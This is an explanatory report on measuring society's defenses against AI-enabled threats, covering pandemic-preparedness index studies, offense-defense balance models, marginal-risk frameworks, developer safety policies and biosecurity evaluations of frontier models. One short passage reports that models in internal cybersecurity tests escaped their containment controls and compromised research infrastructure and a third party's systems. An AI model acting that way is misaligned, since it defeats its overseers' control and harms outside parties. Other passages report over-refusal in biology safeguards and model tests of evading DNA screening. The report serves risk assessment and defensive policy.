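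A society can rank first on a measure of defensive capacity despite a serious weakness if the measure is a weighted average, because strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable when one defense can replace another, but not when several steps must all work. If a laboratory detects every outbreak but the public follows official advice only 20 percent of the time, the average is 60 percent, but the response works only 20 percent of the time.

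### Scores and deaths

The index performed poorly in the first comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. They found a correlation of 0.31, but a useful index should have produced a clearly negative one. The correlation for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review run by the World Health Organization (WHO), was 0.37. The two measures correlated at 0.82 with each other, but neither predicted deaths. By 2022, most published tests had found that the index failed, according to Markovic and colleagues (2022) in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

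However, these tests had serious flaws. The virus reached many rich, well-connected countries early. Countries with good health systems also identify more of their COVID-19 deaths, which makes them look worse. They tend to have older populations too, and older people were much more likely to die.

Later researchers corrected for these differences. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom over time. The correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) examined deaths in the first 300 days, correcting first for undercounting and then for age. With reported deaths, each 10 percent step up the index was associated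 with a death rate about 3 percent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The death rate was about 7 percent lower after correcting for uncounted deaths, and about 10 percent lower after also correcting for age, which was at the edge of statistical significance.

The most favorable result comes from *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), which covered 183 countries. The study used excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal times, including those that nobody attributed to COVID-19. It divided each country's excess deaths by the number that country would have had if people in each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate.

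Suppose the American rate was 1 percent for people over 65 and 0.1 percent for everyone else. At those rates, expected deaths would be 28,000 in a country of 10 million people with 2 million over 65, and 14,500 in a younger country of the same size with 500,000 over 65. If each country had 14,000 excess deaths, their ratios of excess to expected deaths would be 0.50 and 0.97. The older country would have done about twice as well with the same number of excess deaths.

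Before the age adjustment, higher scores went along with slightly more deaths. Afterward the correlation was −0.39, and the link remained when Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. That correlation accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation among countries, while government effectiveness, one entry in the index, accounts for about 36 percent. The United States ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on the age-adjusted measure.

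The favorable result also depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they substituted estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared, and only the risk environment still predicted lower mortality. They note that these alternatives rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, which helps produce the index. NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* states the main finding more confidently than these checks justify.

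Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, had used data from the same institute for 177 countries and found no meaningful link between measures of preparedness and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. They adjusted for more differences between countries, including air pollution, smoking and body weight, which may partly explain their less favorable result. Infection rates were more closely linked to trust. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have reduced infections by about 40 percent, and doing the same for trust in government might have reduced them by about 13 percent.

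The newest test, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids estimated death counts by including only 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker within advanced and emerging economies analyzed separately, and in most years it was not significant in either group. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index is a better marker of a country's general capacity than a predictor of deaths among similar countries. Smaller groups also make a real effect harder to detect, so the weaker link doesn't prove that preparation was useless.

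PHCC, a New Zealand public health center, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with mortality in island countries. Some islands, including New Zealand, kept the virus out for long periods by closing their borders.

The later studies make it unlikely that preparation made outcomes worse, but they give much weaker support for using the score to predict which of two rich countries will do better in the next pandemic. The index's makers now say that it measures capacities and cannot predict how leaders will use them. The GHS Index's 2026 edition for Africa, *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience*, does not rank countries. It reports that the average African score rose by 9.1 points after 2021, to 41.5, and that detection and reporting improved by 20 points. The score for risk environment, the category most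 closely linked to COVID-19 deaths, fell by 1.7 points.

### Methods that observe performance

Other methods test whether a defense works or record how it performed in a real incident. They usually cost more than indicators, and people can game all of them.

| Method | Cost | What it catches | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Low; a few analysts with public data | Missing plans, staff, supplies and laws | Write a plan that nobody intends to follow |
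| Exercises | Moderate to high; months of preparation and many officials' time | Confusion over who decides, and plans that conflict | Choose an easy scenario or rehearse the answers |
| Audits with test cases | Low per test, but testers need permission and secrecy | Controls that exist but don't work | Warn the staff or learn to spot the testers |
| Stress tests | High; detailed internal data and a model | Shortages under a particular shock | Choose a mild shock or look strong only on the test date |
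| Incident records | Moderate; a reporting system and years of data | Failures that nobody thought to test | Leave incidents out or call them minor |

Exercises had already exposed serious problems in the two countries at the top of the 2019 index. In 2016 the British government simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. In 2019 the US health department ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, which revealed supply shortages and confusion over which agency was in charge. Neither government fixed the problems before COVID-19 arrived. Both exercises assumed influenza, so they did little to test defenses against a different kind of virus. The index's indicator for exercising response plans gives countries credit for holding exercises rather than for doing well in them. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between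 that indicator and mortality.

In an audit with test cases, the tester presents a defense with something it should stop. In 2015, American news media reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. An inventory of scanners and trained staff would not have revealed this. Testers can also send a DNA supplier a suspicious but harmless order, or simulate an intrusion at a company, and check whether it is noticed. A perfect result from a small sample can mislead. A supplier that misses one dangerous order in ten would still catch all of 30 test orders about 4 percent of the time.

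Bank regulators use stress tests to check whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a specified recession. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The specified recession and the required level of capital provide the baseline that was missing in Australia.

A stress test for hospitals might suppose that a region has ten hospitals of equal size, each 85 percent full, and that a cyberattack closes two of them. The displaced patients would fill 1.7 hospitals, but the other eight have spare beds equal to only 1.2. To pass, the hospitals could normally be no more than 80 percent full, which would leave just enough free beds in eight of them to take the patients from the other two. However, the test is only as good as its scenario. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and four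 months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Incident records cover real failures, including some that no tester would have thought of. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, and cost more than one billion Australian dollars. The accident showed how much of the country depended on one foreign supplier. Incident records have the same weakness as the early COVID-19 data, because organizations that look harder for incidents will report more of them. They also provide little information about an attack that has never happened.

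An assessor could use indicators to find likely gaps across a whole country, then run more expensive tests on the defenses that matter most against a particular attack.

### Why capacity on paper differs from capacity in use

Some indicators track whether a country has policies or programs but not how well it carries them out. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, places Australia in the top tier of its global cybersecurity index, yet only 15 percent of Australian government entities met required security practices in 2024. The number of African countries with documented biosecurity training rose from 14 to 21 between 2021 and 2026, but most of the programs were occasional rather than standardized or mandatory. This problem can get worse when money or reputation depends on the score, because writing a new policy usually costs less than enforcing it.

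A country may also have resources but fail to use them in time. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the weak American response partly to early rules that delayed the spread of diagnostic tests, strategies that differed between states, and mixed messages that may have discouraged people from following advice. Analysts who counted Russia's equipment before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine also missed much of what determined how well the army could use it.

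The speed of a society's response can matter more than the quantity of its resources, and a count of hospital beds doesn't measure speed. Suppose an outbreak doubles every five days until officials impose controls that stop its growth. Imposing them five days earlier would halve the peak number of patients, which would relieve hospitals as much as doubling their beds. This may help explain why Jang and colleagues found that early detection was significantly associated with lower mortality in 2021, while health system capacity was not.

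Finally, the same resource can appear in several plans. Suppose three towns each rely on the same specialist team of 20 people. Each plan is accurate for an emergency in one town, but together the plans list 60 responders when only 20 exist. Attackers using AI could cause this shortage by hitting many places at once, and an exercise in only one town would not reveal it.

### The state of resilience measures in 2026

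Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against risks from AI. Many of the measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. The examples in the International AI Safety Report, such as medical stockpiles and offline backups, come from experience with other hazards. That experience is relevant, since a backup is useful whether or not the attacker used AI, but it doesn't show whether people can restore their systems fast enough when attacks become quicker and more frequent.

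Defensive capacity is hard to measure partly because researchers still don't know which AI risks are most likely or would do the most damage, so they have trouble designing defenses against them. Bengio and colleagues recommend forecasting a defense's effects, trying it on a small scale, and continuing to measure its results after wider adoption. This would require AI developers, infrastructure operators and public authorities to share data. Some of the available data is only opinion. The report's comparison of countries' readiness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, for instance, uses a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their country was.

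Funding for resilience has grown from a low level. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for projects to protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for a range of causes that includes technical work on resilience, but the pledge alone does not show how much resilience will receive. Bengio and colleagues judge that known spending on resilience is still small relative to investment in AI. Private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. They attribute the shortfall partly to incentives. A company pays the full cost of improving its defenses, but most of the benefit goes to other people, and AI developers bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create.

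## How attack and defense change in relation to each other

A country can improve its defenses and still become less safe if attackers improve faster. The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending in a given field at a given time. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defending ones, the ratio is 3 to 1.

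*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the amount an attacker must spend for each dollar of defense can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gets a new kind of weapon. An attacker's $6 million therefore might not overcome a defender's $2 million. This effect of scale matters for AI because AI often gives both sides more of something they already had, such as attempts to find flaws in software.

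### Why more investment can help attackers first

One of their models covers the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N.

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender missed. In a system with 100 flaws, the attacker can expect nine zero-days if each side finds 10 flaws, 25 if each finds 50, nine again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. As both sides find more flaws at the same rate, the attacker benefits until each has found half of them, and the defender benefits after that.

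When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As the defender's search becomes more complete, the attacker has fewer flaws left to exploit. Similarly, attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

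They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- The defender can stop nearly every attack at a point it has fully covered.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has covered poorly.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through anywhere, and fails if it gets through nowhere.

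Software could meet all four conditions, but the model's other assumptions may not hold once AI is involved. If both sides run the same AI model and it finds the same 50 flaws for each, the attacker ends up with no zero-days rather than 25, so shared tools favor the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers introduce 20 a month and the defender finds 15, the defender never catches up. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought automated flaw-finding could help either side in the short term. They expected it to favor defenders decisively in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

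### How faster defense can leave more exposure

In the zero-day model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, software makers still have to write a patch and users have to install it, while attackers race to exploit the flaw.

Suppose attackers need 40 days to exploit a published flaw, and defenders install the patch in 30, with 10 days to spare. AI then cuts the attackers' time to five days and the defenders' time to 20. Patching takes a third less time, but attackers now have 15 days to break into unpatched systems. To avoid any exposure, defenders would have to patch in five days, six times as fast as they did before AI.

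Exposure is the patching time minus the attackers' time, or zero if the attackers are slower. If AI had halved both times, to 20 days for attackers and 15 for patching, the defenders would still have been safe. An assessor needs to know both times, because a percentage improvement on one side doesn't show whether exposure rose or fell. The organizations that lose most are those that were just fast enough, since slower ones were already exposed.

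### Measuring marginal risk step by step

Neither model says how much of a danger comes from a particular AI release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for estimating this marginal risk. They were concerned with open-weight models, because a developer cannot take such a model back or monitor how people use it. Their framework has six steps, which they applied to the automated search for software flaws:

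1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers might be individual hackers, small groups or states, using a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Defenders could run similar tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything.
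4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Models could also improve the defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumed that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved.

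They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce images of specific individuals and there were few good defenses. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they could not establish on their own that open models had increased the risk.

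The 2024 conclusion about software flaws is now nearly three years old, and its assumption about the balance between attack and defense looks much weaker. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has since completed an attack on a simulated network. That result shows ability rather than actual misuse, but an assessor would now need to check the conclusion before reusing it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only dangers that people have already thought of and doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release one. The result also depends on whether an assessor compares an open release with a world without the model or with a release in which the developer keeps the weights and blocks some requests. The second comparison makes sense only if the assessor also checks how easily users can get around the blocks.

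### The baseline problem

Marginal risk can look small at every step while total risk grows quickly. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 20 percent to the risk that existed just before it. If the risk starts at 100, it rises to 120, 144, 173, 207 and 249. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of 20 percent, but together they have multiplied the risk by about 2.5. If society could tolerate at most a doubling, the fourth release pushed the risk past that limit, even though it added the same percentage as the first three.

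Releasing two similar models at the same time can make the problem worse. Suppose either model alone would double the risk, and the second adds nothing further. Each developer can then say that its model makes no difference because the other is available, so both estimates of marginal risk are zero even though the risk has doubled.

Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would show the accumulated increase, but not how much a developer could reduce risk by withholding its own model. In the example with five releases, withholding the fifth would lower the risk from 249 to 207, a reduction of about 17 percent that leaves it well above the starting level of 100. An assessor needs the total to judge how much defense society now needs, and the marginal figure to help a developer decide about its own release.

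### What companies do about other developers' models

Some companies measure danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, by contrast, a model might stay below the threshold because a competitor had already released something equally dangerous.

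Other developers' behavior now matters more when companies decide which safeguards to adopt. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

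The older policy was less firm than it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, notes that earlier versions also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises the company would not keep. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

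OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will sufficiently minimize the risks of a model that reaches its High threshold before deploying it. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

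These conditions are sensible for a single adjustment. But the baseline problem returns if several companies adjust in turn, since each could judge its own change too small to matter. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add up the changes across companies.

### The adaptation window

Dangerous abilities take time to spread, which leaves an adaptation window between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, when society can build defenses. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this window an "adaptation buffer" and proposes making the most of it. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) explains that the best model at any moment tends to cost more than its predecessors, but the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly.

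Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score fell about tenfold in a year. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks, so the size needed for real tasks may have fallen less. If the computing power needed for an ability also fell tenfold a year, an attacker who could afford only a thousandth of it today could afford all of it in three years.

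For this reason, Toner opposes trying to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists indefinitely. She compares this to trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in a world where each weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

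Toner suggests two ways to gain time for adaptation. Developers can delay the wide release of a new ability, and researchers can forecast it earlier, so that defenders start work before the first model has it. Suppose researchers predict an ability six months before it first appears, and an open model matches it eight months after it appears. Defenders who act on the forecast have 14 months. If the defense takes 24 months to build, society will be exposed for 10 months, unless someone delays the open model or speeds up the defense.

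The window can be much shorter than two years. In AISI's cyber tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months. The window can also end abruptly. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. If AI progress is very fast, she expects adaptation might not be enough to avoid catastrophe, though she still considers it a better focus than restricting access.

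### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe what society could do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which abilities developers create or how those abilities spread. They trace how the use of a model leads to an initial harm and then to a wider impact, and they sort defensive measures by where they interrupt this chain.

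| Category | Aim | Against targeted scam emails | Against attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make harmful use harder or more costly | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defend | Make harmful use less likely to succeed | Staff training and warnings about suspicious messages | AI tools that find and patch flaws; sharing information about attacks |
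| Remedy | Limit the damage after an attack succeeds | False documents planted among the real ones | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the power grid |

The effects of measures from different categories multiply, like those of defenses at different steps of an attack chain. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defense halves the share that succeed, and remedies halve the damage from each success, expected harm falls by seven-eighths. A country therefore doesn't need a near-perfect measure in any one category. The categories also help an assessor notice gaps in a plan, such as a lack of spending on recovery from attacks.

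Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring the results. This can be slow even when the danger is widely understood, as with smoking, which governments took decades to act against. If one cycle takes three years and dangerous capabilities spread within one year, society will keep preparing for older models than the ones attackers are using.

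### Whether defenders can use the same models first

A more optimistic argument is that defenders can get the best models before attackers do. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this for cybersecurity, where a frontier model could find and fix flaws before attackers have a model good enough to exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says cyber defenders are now in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give them a real but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to use this period to repair weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available.

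The argument holds only if the right defenders have access. Limiting a model to trusted partners can shut out small hospitals and water companies. This matters less when a partner makes widely used software, because its patches protect every customer who installs them. But no outside software maker can repair weaknesses in an organization's own setup, such as a forgotten old server, so being shut out matters more there. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) warns that people without expertise or a reliable internet connection may be unable to use AI defensively, which leaves them more vulnerable.

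A model can do harm during the window even if no outside attacker gains access to it. OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, its own models got past the controls meant to contain them. They compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Cost can favor either side. Suppose using an AI model to check a system for flaws costs $200, and one system in 20 has a serious flaw. An attacker who will settle for any victim can expect to find a vulnerable system after spending about $4,000. Checking all 1,000 systems in a region would cost $200,000, and the defenders would then have to pay for repairs. But each organization pays only for its own systems, and it can give the model source code and records that outsiders don't have. The most vulnerable organizations are likely to be those that can't afford even a cheap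 check or don't know they need one.

Early access also helps only if defenders put the model to use in time. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do, and need one more month to start using it. If a hospital takes nine months to approve the model, train staff and connect it to its systems, it starts two months after the attackers, despite having had access first. In symbols,

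head start = attackers' delay in access + attackers' setup time − defenders' setup time.

Setup times for new defensive models probably vary widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. These figures cover general AI use, so they are only a rough guide to how much security teams use it. But a country with little experience of AI will probably find it harder to use a new defensive model quickly.

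The argument is weakest where defense depends on physical work. A model might help design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. If design takes 30 days of a 300-day process, making design instant saves only a tenth of the time. Biological attackers also face slow laboratory work, so AI doesn't automatically favor them. But once an outbreak begins, it can spread without further effort from the attacker, while defenders still have to wait for factories and deliveries. In these fields, defenders gain more from early warning than from early access to a model, because they can use the time to stockpile masks, expand disease monitoring and build manufacturing capacity. Toner lists measures like these among her examples and treats defensive AI as only one part of the strategy.

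### Where attack may stay ahead

All these plans assume that defense can eventually catch up, which may be false in some fields. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that uses interceptors to defend itself against missiles. Suppose there are A missiles and D interceptors, divided evenly among the missiles, and each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile. If every surviving missile hits the ship, the expected number of hits is

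A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

With P at one-half, 10 missiles against 20 interceptors produce 2.5 hits, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors produce 25, so equal growth on both sides favors the attacker at every level. The ship can't surround itself with a complete wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. It could limit the damage by outspending the attacker, but holding the number of hits at 2.5 against 100 missiles would take about 540 interceptors, a 27-fold increase compared with the attacker's tenfold increase.

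Corsi and colleagues suspect that attack has a similar advantage in many uses of AI, because exploiting one weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything, and because defenders must keep adjusting to new threats. They also stress that the balance differs from field to field, so a disadvantage for defenders in one field doesn't imply a disadvantage everywhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens and scam emails for future work, but their conditions suggest which defenses to look for. A defender who needs a separate vaccine for each pathogen may be in the warship's position, because there could be too many possible pathogens to prepare for. Protective masks and clean indoor air may come closer to covering every point, because they work against many airborne pathogens at once. Training will probably never stop every employee from falling for a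 scam email. A login system that makes a stolen password useless protects everyone who uses it from one kind of attack, though attackers can still trick employees in other ways. An assessor who finds attack ahead in a field should therefore ask whether a different kind of defense would change the balance before concluding that attack's lead is permanent.

If no such defense exists, a longer adaptation window only postpones the problem. This makes the case for withholding the ability, or controlling the materials an attacker needs, stronger than Toner's general argument suggests, though withholding still gets harder as costs fall. A government that could neither stop the ability from spreading nor block most attacks would have to rely on deterring attacks and limiting the damage from those that succeed.

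## Biosecurity: model capabilities against screening, detection and response

A deliberate epidemic requires someone who wants to cause one, the knowledge and practical skill to make a pathogen, the materials, and a society that fails to stop the spread. Of these, AI models most directly affect the knowledge. Defenders can build safeguards into the models and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Once people fall ill, defenders depend on outbreak detection, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), hospitals and health departments.

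### How developers rate the newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their best models as able to help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Neither company thinks its models can yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology but not Critical. OpenAI bases the High rating mainly on four written tests of laboratory knowledge, on which it compares the model's performance with that of human experts.

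| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in well-known published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in experts' own unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The model often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on its score by counting every refusal as correct. The model passes the practical knowledge test only when refusals are counted this way. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says further laboratory trials might change it.

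For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The model fell short on all four tests and did no better than its predecessor on one of them. OpenAI admits it is hard to say what score should count as dangerous, and it set the thresholds partly by asking outside experts.

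SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, also examined GPT-6 Astra before release. The model scored a record 57.8 percent on SecureBio's virology test but scored below its predecessor on another knowledge test. It improved more on long computing tasks. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, a version without safeguards reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for the predecessor. On a test of evading DNA screening, it scored 0.728, almost the same as the predecessor's 0.726, and SecureBio's experts were unsure whether its best answer would work in practice. In April, SecureBio had found that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests, while the results on agent tasks were less conclusive.

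Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for replacing the experts needed to develop new ones. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only CB-1, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating in September, "with some uncertainty".

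In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. The automated tests are also getting old. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the rating of Mythos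 5.1, Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May.

Government testers at AISI similarly reported in 2025 that models beat specialists on biology questions and helped non-experts write feasible laboratory plans.

### What a model cannot supply

An attacker still needs materials, which must come from suppliers who may ask questions, from nature, or from a laboratory that holds them. The attacker also needs practical skill. In the largest public trial, models from mid-2025 did not help novices complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks. Lack of skill is less of a barrier for groups, which can recruit a trained biologist or pay a contract laboratory.

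Few people seem to want to cause an epidemic. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so neither case could have become an epidemic. The two cases suggest that intent and skill rarely occur together. If so, a model that gives skill to people who already have the intent could greatly increase the risk.

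### Safeguards on models

The layers of defense differ widely in their legal basis, who pays for them and how quickly they could improve. The times below are rough estimates for the United States.

| Layer | Legal status | Who pays | Time to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models | California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | Developers | Days or weeks for a filter |
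| DNA screening | A federal policy binds researchers with federal life sciences funding | Suppliers, with testing by NIST | About a year under the policy; longer for a new law |
| Outbreak detection | States require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases | Federal grants and state budgets | Months to expand existing sampling; years for a new network |
| Medical countermeasures | Regulators can authorize products early in an emergency | Federal contracts and manufacturers | Months for a new vaccine; years for new factories |
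| Hospitals and health departments | Medicare requires hospitals to have emergency plans and run exercises | Mostly their own budgets | Weeks to distribute stored supplies; years to train staff |

Developers can change safeguards on their own models faster than governments can change any other layer of defense. In November Anthropic kept Fable safeguarded and Mythos restricted, and biomedical organizations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to trick it into giving harmful help, even without the separate classifiers that also protect the released product.

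Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent in August 2026 because they were stopping too much harmless work. The model still blocks work in virology and toxicology that people could misuse. The 85 percent figure doesn't show whether the change made the model less safe. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests a day, five of them malicious, and the new one blocks 150. If those 150 include all five malicious requests, the change made science easier without reducing safety, but if they include only two, it was a serious loss.

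These safeguards cover only models that developers keep under their own control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections. If open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in biology, as they do on cyber tasks, safeguards on closed models mostly provide time to strengthen screening, detection and response.

### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an ordered sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Biosecurity experts have put a lot of work into this screening because it is one of the few points where a digital plan has to become a physical object. For years, screening was voluntary and often ineffective. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed orders that should have raised suspicion with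 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Anyone with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen all but the shortest orders with NIST-verified software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New synthesizers may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

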